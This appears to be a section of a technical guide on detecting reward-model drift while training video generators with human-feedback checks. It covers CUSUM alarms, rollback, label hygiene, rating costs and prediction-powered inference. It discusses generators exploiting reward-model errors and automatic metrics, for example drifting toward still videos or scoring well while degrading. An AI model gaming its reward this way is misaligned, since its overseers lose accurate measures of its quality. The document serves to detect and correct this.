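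The 5% need not be divided evenly. Alpha spending, a method from clinical trials, fixes in advance how much of the total to use at each look at the data. A team might allow 0.25% for each of the first five checks and 0.75% for each of the last five, when the generator has changed more. The same idea applies within a check. Testing the accumulated votes at five equally spaced points, at the 5% level each time, gives a false alarm about 14% of the time. Using about 1.6% each time lowers this to 5%.

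If the team wants to check the results after every vote, it can use a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals with a 95% probability that every one contains the true win rate. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. A common version is about 55% wider even at the sample size it suits best. With 600 votes and a win rate near 50%, the margin is about 6.2 points, compared with 4.0 for an ordinary interval.

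These methods control false alarms, but testing each check separately wastes evidence when several in a row point the same way. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum and long used in factory quality control, adds the evidence up. Suppose agreement was 75% in a large first check and each later check has 200 judgments, for a standard error of 3.1 points. After each check, the team updates a running total:

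new total = max(0, old total + (75 − observed agreement) − 1.5)

The 1.5 points, half a standard error, stop ordinary fluctuations from accumulating. The alarm sounds when the total exceeds 12.2 points, or four standard errors.

| Check | Observed agreement | Shortfall | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 70% | 5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 71% | 4 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 70% | 5 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 70% | 5 | 13.0 |

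No single result shows the 6-point shortfall needed for significance, but the fifth check triggers the alarm. With these settings, a stable reward model causes a false alarm about once in 340 checks, and a lasting 5-point fall takes about four checks to detect on average. Testing each result separately, with the same false-alarm rate, would take nearly eight.

CUSUM depends heavily on its baseline. If the first check overestimated agreement by 3 points, the total would climb steadily and set off a false alarm after about eight checks. This is another reason to make the first check much larger than the others.

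### How long a failure goes unnoticed

Suppose a sudden and lasting change happens at a random moment between two checks that are T steps apart. The next check comes T/2 steps later on average. If each check detects the change with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the expected number of checks up to and including the first detection is 1/0.8 = 1.25. The extra 0.25 of a check adds 0.25T. If people need the equivalent of L training steps to finish their judgments, then

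expected delay = T/2 + 0.25T + L = 0.75T + L

More generally, with power p, the expected delay is T(1/p − 1/2) + L. If a team halves the interval without spending more, each check gets half the votes, and its power falls from 80% to about 51%. The expected delay, apart from labelling, is then 0.73 times the original interval, compared with 0.75 before, and false alarms come twice as often. Checking four times as often with a quarter of the votes per check gives 0.74. A team that tests each check separately therefore gains almost nothing from smaller, more frequent checks with power below 80%.

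A team can base the interval T on the amount of training it is willing to lose. If it accepts an average delay of 300 steps and judging takes as long as 60 steps, T can be (300 − 60) / 0.75 = 320 steps. If judging alone takes longer than the acceptable delay, no interval is short enough, and the team has to pause training during each check.

The alternative for short runs is to save checkpoints and have people judge them afterwards. Finding a problem late in a two-hour run wastes little computing, and the team can return to an earlier checkpoint. The loss is larger in a long run. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, needed about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer with reinforcement learning.

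The formula is too optimistic for gradual drift, because the change is still small at the first checks. A win-rate check with 80% power to detect a 10-point margin has only 29% power to detect a 5-point margin.

### After an alarm

The first response to an alarm is to pause training and repeat the check with new pairs from the same checkpoint. Suppose one check in ten follows a real decline, each check has 80% power, and 2.5% of the other checks raise a false alarm. Then 100 checks would produce 8 real alarms and about 2 false ones. A repeat of the same size would rule out nearly all the false alarms but fail to confirm a fifth of the real ones. Doubling the number of judgments in the repeat would reduce that fifth to about 2%. The team should estimate the size of the decline from the new judgments alone, because the ones that triggered the alarm probably exaggerate it.

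The team should also look at the anchor pairs, since changing the generator would not help if the raters' judgments have shifted.

If the decline is real, the team can roll back to the last checkpoint that passed. But a check with 80% power misses one sudden decline in five, so that checkpoint may already have the fault. People should compare it with an older checkpoint before training resumes.

Rolling back without changing anything else invites the same failure. Su and colleagues went back to step 300 of the slower run described above, the one that later almost stopped producing motion, and refitted the reward model's final layers. They then continued from this shared checkpoint with three different objectives for the generator. The table lists the last reported checkpoint of each, with a range where they tried two settings:

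| Objective after the shared checkpoint | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the reward towards a fixed target | 56.9 | 64.1 | 96.7 |
| Match the reward of a preferred real video | 69.4 | 65.9 | 95.9 |
| Match its reward and stay close to its features | 81.9–84.7 | 61.2–61.5 | 91.2–91.4 |
| None (original generator) | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 |

With the old objective, motion fell below its original level even though the reward model had just been refitted. The generator never reached the fixed reward target, so training kept pushing it toward that target at every step. Matching a real video's reward instead removed that pressure, and motion did not fall. The third objective increased motion but lowered imaging quality and subject consistency.

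A milder response is to strengthen the anchor that ties the generator to its starting point or to real videos. The team can raise the KL penalty or give more weight to learning from real videos. *KVPO* uses a KL penalty and also skips any update in which no candidate earns more reward than the current anchor video. A stronger anchor limits the damage but does not correct the reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping.

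If the fault is specific, a second reward may counter it. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* found that training on the image reward HPSv3 alone pushed the generator towards still videos, so a motion reward was added. Another way to limit the damage is to train on the learned reward for less time. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open language model, puts the learned-reward stage last for this reason.

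When people consistently disagree with the reward model about the new clips, the team has to label clips from the current checkpoint and refit the model to correct the errors that the generator is now exploiting. The training set should also include clips from earlier stages, so that the reward model does not lose what it learned from them. Seedance's developers report that labelled videos from several sources, including different stages of their generator, helped the reward model generalise. After refitting, the team needs a new baseline for agreement and should reset its CUSUM total to zero.

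### Keeping test labels out of training

Labels used to refit a reward model cannot also test it. A large network can memorise 200 preference pairs and match the human labels on all of them, yet match only 65% on new pairs. If the team tested on the refitting labels, agreement would appear to recover after every alarm, even if refitting had not improved the model on new pairs.

Choosing between reward models causes a subtler version of the problem. Suppose a team refits its reward model in five ways, each with a true agreement rate of 65%, and keeps the one that does best on 200 test pairs. If the five results vary independently, the winner will score about 69% on average. This score is too high, even though no test label entered the training data, because the same pairs were used to pick the winner. Christiano and colleagues held out 37% of their comparisons from each reward model in their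 ensemble and used these to adjust the training settings. Such held-out comparisons are useful for tuning, but a final test needs different ones.

The team should therefore assign labels to training or testing before anyone sees the results. It should split them by reference image or prompt, because two pairs showing the same dog in the same garden are too similar for one to be used in training and the other in testing. Once a check is complete, the team can add its labels to the training set, as long as the next check uses new images. The anchor pairs must never be added, because their results have to be comparable across rounds.

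Human checks can also become a training signal for the generator. If a team compares ten checkpoints with the starting generator and releases the one with the highest win rate, its measured win rate probably overstates its true win rate, because chance variation in the votes helped determine which checkpoint scored highest. The team should estimate the released generator's win rate from votes that it did not use to choose the checkpoint.

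## What a check costs and how to lower the cost

Suppose a reward model's rate of picking the consensus choice falls from 90% of pairs to 80%. Detecting this drop takes about 200 judgments per check if raters never disagree, and about 1,900 if they disagree as much as those in the IsoVRBench study. The team pays for the judgments, rater training, discarded work and clip rendering.

### A cost formula

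One check costs

w · (N·t + R·h) / (1 − d) + V·s·g

N is the number of usable judgments, t the hours each one takes and w the hourly pay. Each of the R raters also spends h hours on training and control pairs, and d is the share of raters whose work the team pays for but discards. V is the number of new clips, s the length of each in seconds and g the price of rendering one second of video. The formula leaves out platform fees and staff time. For a small check, a day of an engineer's time could cost more than everything else.

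### Published times and pay

Zhang and colleagues found that many papers on video generation don't report what raters earned. *Animation2Code* (2026), a benchmark of models that write code to reproduce a short animation, reports pay and workload in unusual detail. Raters saw a reference clip above two candidates and answered three questions about which candidate matched it better. A session had 30 comparisons and two attention checks. The researchers estimated that it would take 15 minutes and paid $4.50, or $18 an hour. Each usable comparison therefore took an estimated 30 seconds and cost 15 cents.

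The researchers recruited 93 raters, and 28 of them failed a hidden check in which all three clips were identical. Ten of the 28 also failed a check that told them which answer to choose, and the researchers asked these ten to withdraw their work. The other 18 received $2 each. The 1,950 usable comparisons cost $328.50, or 17 cents each. Paying everyone in full would have raised this to 21 cents.

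Other projects paid less. Raters for *PlaylistEval* (2026), a benchmark for judges of very long videos, earned $8.23 an hour on average. *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models* (2026) uses $8 an hour, the minimum that the recruitment platform Prolific recommends. Zhang and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers 5 cents per pair to answer six questions. This rate is a poor guide to a fair budget, because a worker would have to finish each pair in under 23 seconds to earn $8 an hour.

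*SLVMEval* (2026) used long videos, averaging 19 minutes. The researchers paid about $2,685 for 3,793 tasks, or 71 cents each. They define a task as one pair, but also report that five workers judged each of 4,239 candidate pairs, which would make about 21,000 judgments at 13 cents each. They barred 227 of their 736 workers from later tasks for unreliable answers, about the same share as failed the hidden check in *Animation2Code*.

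*Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* puts human judging at about 30 hours per model. The SimuScene test set has 334 scenarios with eight outputs each, so this is about 40 seconds per output if one person judged each output. If two people did, as in the project's validation of its automatic judge, it is about 20 seconds per judgment.

Training costs vary more than judging costs, depending on the skill required. In *Animation2Code*, raters read three pages and answered three practice questions. *VideoScore2*'s 15 annotators completed pilot rounds of 30 to 50 videos, and reviewers then spot-checked 10% to 20% of the data. For *Reward Lightning* (2026), a project on fast video generation, five professional annotators each rated 200 pilot pairs and then discussed their disagreements. That pilot took 1,000 ratings, five times as many as a 200-judgment check.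 The annotators for *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) needed one and a half to three months of paid training before they could describe videos accurately enough. Viewers who only say which clip they prefer need far less training.

Rendering prices also vary widely. *TasteRoute* (2026), a project that matches users with video generators, lists prices from 1 cent to 14 cents per second of 720p video, and *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction* gives 15 cents for Seedance 2.0. A team that runs its own generator pays for computing instead, so these prices are only a rough guide to its costs.

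### Two checks and a schedule of ten

The budgets below use these inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time per judgment | 30 seconds | Estimate in *Animation2Code* |
| Pay | $18 an hour | *Animation2Code* |
| Discarded raters | 30% | Share that failed a check in *Animation2Code*; full pay for them is assumed |
| Training | 10 minutes per rater | Assumed |
| Control pairs | 16 per rater, or 8 minutes | Assumed |
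| New clips | Two of 5 seconds for each judgment | Assumed |
| Rendering | 7 cents per second | A mid-range price in *TasteRoute* |

The number of raters is also an assumption. The small check uses 10 raters, so that no one casts more than 20 votes, and the large one uses 38, who cast 50 votes each.

| | 200 judgments | 1,900 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Judging time | 1.7 hours | 15.8 hours |
| Training and controls | 3.0 hours | 11.4 hours |
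| Pay, including discarded raters | $120 | $700 |
| Rendering | $140 | $1,330 |
| **One check** | **$260** | **$2,030** |
| Ten checks | $2,600 | $20,300 |
| Ten checks, corrected for repeated tests | $4,400 | $34,500 |

The last row multiplies the cost by 1.7, the increase in sample size that a Bonferroni correction for ten tests requires. One large check costs $890 at the lowest rendering price and $3,550 at the highest. Cutting pay to $8 an hour would save only about $390. Doubling the number of raters, with 25 votes each, would add about $290, which may be worth paying to cover a wider range of tastes.

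One vote per pair is no longer the cheapest design, because rendering costs more than rater pay in these budgets. In the large check, a new pair costs 70 cents and a vote about 37 cents. Collecting three votes on each of 760 pairs would take 2,280 votes to reach about the same precision, but would lower the total from $2,030 to about $1,370. This estimate assumes that raters and the reward model err independently. The design also leaves fewer images to represent the generator's range.

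### Compared with the training run

Li and colleagues used 128 H200 GPUs for each of their generator training runs. They report 300 training steps but not how long a run took, so we can estimate only the hourly cost. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the hardware costs $384 an hour. One small check then costs the same as 41 minutes of training, and one large check the same as 5.3 hours. The corrected schedule of ten large checks costs the same as 90 hours of training.

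A check adds proportionally more to the cost of a smaller run. SimuScene's reinforcement learning took 576 GPU-hours, or about $1,730 at the same price. Thirty hours of judging at $18 an hour would add $540, nearly a third as much. The two-hour CoRe run on four GPUs would cost about $24, less than a tenth of the cost of the small check. A team doing many such runs would do better to compare a few finished generators than to check each run.

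Li and colleagues also rendered one video for each of 512 held-out prompts every 50 steps to validate their generators. A team that saves such clips can pair the new ones with those from an earlier checkpoint and measure a win rate without rendering more. If there are no ties, 512 votes give 80% power to detect a true win rate of about 56%. Measuring the agreement rate would require a second clip from the same checkpoint for each prompt.

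### Skipping comparisons in T2VHE

Zhang and colleagues' T2VHE protocol includes a procedure, called dynamic evaluation, that reduces the number of pairs people judge. They tested it on their 2,000 pairs of videos, which cover all ten pairings of five generators on 200 prompts. The procedure works as follows:

1. Every generator starts with the same strength.
2. Software scores each video on seven automatic measures, including subject consistency, flicker and dynamic degree, and adds up the normalised scores.
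3. The software sorts the prompts so that those whose videos have the most similar totals come first.
4. People judge the first 200 pairs, and the Rao-Kupper model estimates each generator's strength on each question.
5. The remaining pairs arrive in batches of 80. The software randomly skips some of them, mostly pairs whose generators are far apart in strength, and updates the strengths after every five batches.
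6. Judging stops when the rankings on every question have stayed the same over several updates.

Annotators judged 1,068 pairs on average, or 53% of the total, and the rankings on all six questions matched those from judging every pair. Zhang and colleagues list 1,116 skipped comparisons. Of these, 848 involved Gen2, which was much stronger than the other generators, and only 51 were between the three weakest, which were close in strength. Three of the counts exceed the 200 comparisons available for each pair of generators, so some must be wrong or combined across annotators. The rule as written is also reversed, because it would skip close pairs most often.

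This procedure could greatly help a team find the best of ten saved checkpoints. Ten checkpoints form 45 pairs per prompt, and few votes are enough to rule out the worst ones. Zhang and colleagues simulated the procedure with two to four generators and extrapolated to larger numbers. The number of judgments grew almost in proportion to the number of generators, whereas the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of that number.

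A check for drift usually compares two checkpoints of similar quality, so few comparisons can be skipped. A stable ranking is also weak evidence that one checkpoint is better. If the two are equally good, the one that leads after 200 votes stays ahead through vote 600 about 39% of the time.

Sorting pairs by automatic scores biases the sample when judging stops early, because people have then seen mostly pairs with similar scores. Zhang and colleagues found that food and architecture were more common among these pairs than vehicles, scenery and animals. If a generator has learned to exploit one of the automatic measures, its new clips may score very differently from the old ones. The pairs that would reveal the problem then come last and may never be judged.

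### Prediction-powered inference

Instead of deciding which pairs people can skip, a team can combine their votes with automatic scores on many more pairs. Prediction-powered inference does this and uses the pairs that people judged to correct the scores' bias. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply it to comparisons between two systems. Their estimate is

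λ · (average score on unjudged pairs) + average of (human vote − λ · score) on judged pairs

For a win rate, a vote or score is 1 if it favours the new checkpoint and 0 if it favours the old one. The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the scores. At λ = 0, the estimate is the human win rate.

Suppose a reward model compares 2,000 pairs of new and old clips, and people judge a random 200 of them. On those 200, people choose the new clip 51% of the time and the reward model chooses it 60% of the time. On the other 1,800, the reward model chooses it 62% of the time. With λ = 1, the estimate is 62 + (51 − 60) = 53%. The second term corrects for the reward model's 9-point overestimate of the win rate on the judged pairs.

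Full weight on the scores is too high here, because the reward model disagrees with people so often that the correction adds more noise than the extra pairs remove. If the model and people agree on 73% of the judged pairs, the best λ is about 0.43, which gives an estimate of 51.9%. The standard error falls from 3.5 points to 3.2, about what 248 votes would give without the scores.

When unjudged pairs far outnumber judged ones, the share of votes saved is about the squared correlation between the human and automatic differences. If each checkpoint wins about half the pairs, the correlation is twice the agreement rate minus one. At 73% agreement, the correlation is 0.46 and the saving is about 0.46², or 21%.

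Disagreement between raters further limits the saving. A score can reflect differences between pairs, but it cannot predict how raters will differ on the same pair. The saving therefore cannot exceed ρ, the share of variation in votes that comes from differences between pairs. In the IsoVRBench comparisons of trained generators, Fleiss' kappa was 0.18, so even a perfect score could have saved only about 18% of single votes.

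### When the reward under test supplies the scores

The estimate remains valid if the reward model has drifted, provided that people judge a random sample of the same pairs. The saving does not hold up so well:

| Agreement between reward model and people | Votes saved | Votes needed instead of 1,050 |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 21% | 830 |
| 65% | 9% | 960 |
| 60% | 4% | 1,010 |
| 50% | 0% | 1,050 |

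Without automatic scores, 1,050 votes give 90% power to detect a true win rate of 55%. A team that used automatic scores, assumed 73% agreement and collected 830 votes would have only about 84% power if agreement had fallen to 60%. It should therefore base the number of votes on how far it thinks agreement could fall from the level measured before training.

Optimisation can also erase most of the saving, because after training on the reward, the reward model may score the new clip higher in 95% of pairs. If people split evenly, the reward model's choices can then save at most 5% of the votes, even if people agree with it on every pair where it scores the other clip higher. The size of the reward gap preserves more information than the choice alone.

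An independent judge's choices can help estimate how often the reward model agrees with people, because a person is more likely to disagree with the reward model on pairs where the judge does. The reward model's own choices give no information about where a person would disagree, since they match themselves on every pair. If the judge matches people on 72% of pairs, and the reward model matches people on 65% and the judge on 65%, using the judge as the predictor would save about 15% of the votes.

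An independent judge may start out slightly worse at predicting the win rate. GPT-4.1 chose the intended video in 70% of IsoVRBench pairs, compared with 73% for VideoReward. If human votes matched the intended answers, those rates would correspond to savings of 16% and 22%. But the generator has not been trained to score well with GPT-4.1, so GPT-4.1's accuracy should hold up better than VideoReward's. GPT-4.1 can still miss the fault that matters. On shuffled clips, it was right 59% of the time, and the saving would be about 3%.

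*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several judges with different prices. For example, the reward model could score every pair, a more expensive vision-language judge a subset, and people a smaller subset still. Scores from each more reliable source are used to correct those from the cheaper one. In the paper's experiments with language models, the method relied on cheaper judges when the budget was small and added better ones as the budget grew. It needs an estimate, from a pilot or earlier data, of how the judges' errors are related. An estimate made before training may be out of date by the time of the check.

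Prediction-powered inference also needs extra pairs, and rendering them can cost more than the votes it saves. With a correlation of 0.46, an extra pair is worth rendering only if rendering it costs less than about 27% of the price of a vote. At 37 cents per vote, that limit is 10 cents per pair. If the older clip already exists, rendering the new five-second clip must cost less than 2 cents per second.

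Using existing clips avoids this problem, but a team may have few of them. If a team has 512 pairs from validation and people judge 200 of them, automatic scores on the rest are worth about 30 more votes, which would cost $11. The method is more useful when a team has saved thousands of suitable clips. Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested it on six collections of machine translation judgments, so its savings on video are still unmeasured.

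### Other ways to save

*Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026) relies more heavily on automatic scores. Its model first learns from many judges' scores which skills each prompt requires and how good each generator is at them. It then uses a small set of human labels to learn how much people care about each skill. On images and text, it recovered rankings for separate categories of prompt with as little as 10% of the human labels. In a check for reward drift, this method could hide the failure. If no judge's score reflects a fault, the model learns no skill that corresponds to it, and the human labels can only reweight the skills it did learn.

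Choosing pairs with large reward gaps saves votes, but not necessarily much money. The illustrative check for an image-to-video reward rendered 1,000 pairs so that people could judge 200, half of them confident pairs. At 7 cents per second, rendering would cost $700. Rendering 500 pairs would have been enough to get the 100 confident ones, for $350 in rendering and $120 in pay. Judging all 500 would cost only $64 more and give a better estimate of overall agreement.

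Targeting also biases the overall rate unless the team reweights the results. Reweighting cannot correct this bias if the team leaves out all pairs with small reward gaps.

Anchor pairs cost nothing to render after the first round. The main danger is choosing them by their results, which random selection avoids. Suppose a reward model picks the consensus choice 90% of the time and each rater picks it 72% of the time. If the team keeps only pairs on which one rater agreed with the reward model, agreement starts at 100%, but new raters will agree with the model on only about 70% of those pairs. The team may mistake this drop for a change in taste.

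The team can also invite back raters who passed the controls. If they need no more training and none fail, pay for the large check falls from $700 to about $375. But experienced raters may notice faults that ordinary viewers miss, or remember the anchor pairs. The team could measure the difference between returning and new raters by including a few new ones in every round.

Finally, the team can stop collecting votes as soon as the result is clear. If the team tests at five equally spaced points, at the 1.6% level each time, it has to plan for about 23% more votes than a single test to keep 80% power. If there is a real change of the planned size, the check will often stop early and use about 20% fewer votes on average than a single test. If nothing has changed, the check will use about 20% more.

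If one check in ten involves a real decline, early stopping would therefore increase the average number of votes by about 16%. A much stricter threshold at the first few tests reduces this increase to a few percent, but fewer checks then stop early. Early stopping also exaggerates the change, because a check is most likely to stop when chance has pushed the result away from 50%. The first votes may come from unusually quick raters or from one time zone, so the team should release the work in batches, each with a similar mix of people and prompts.
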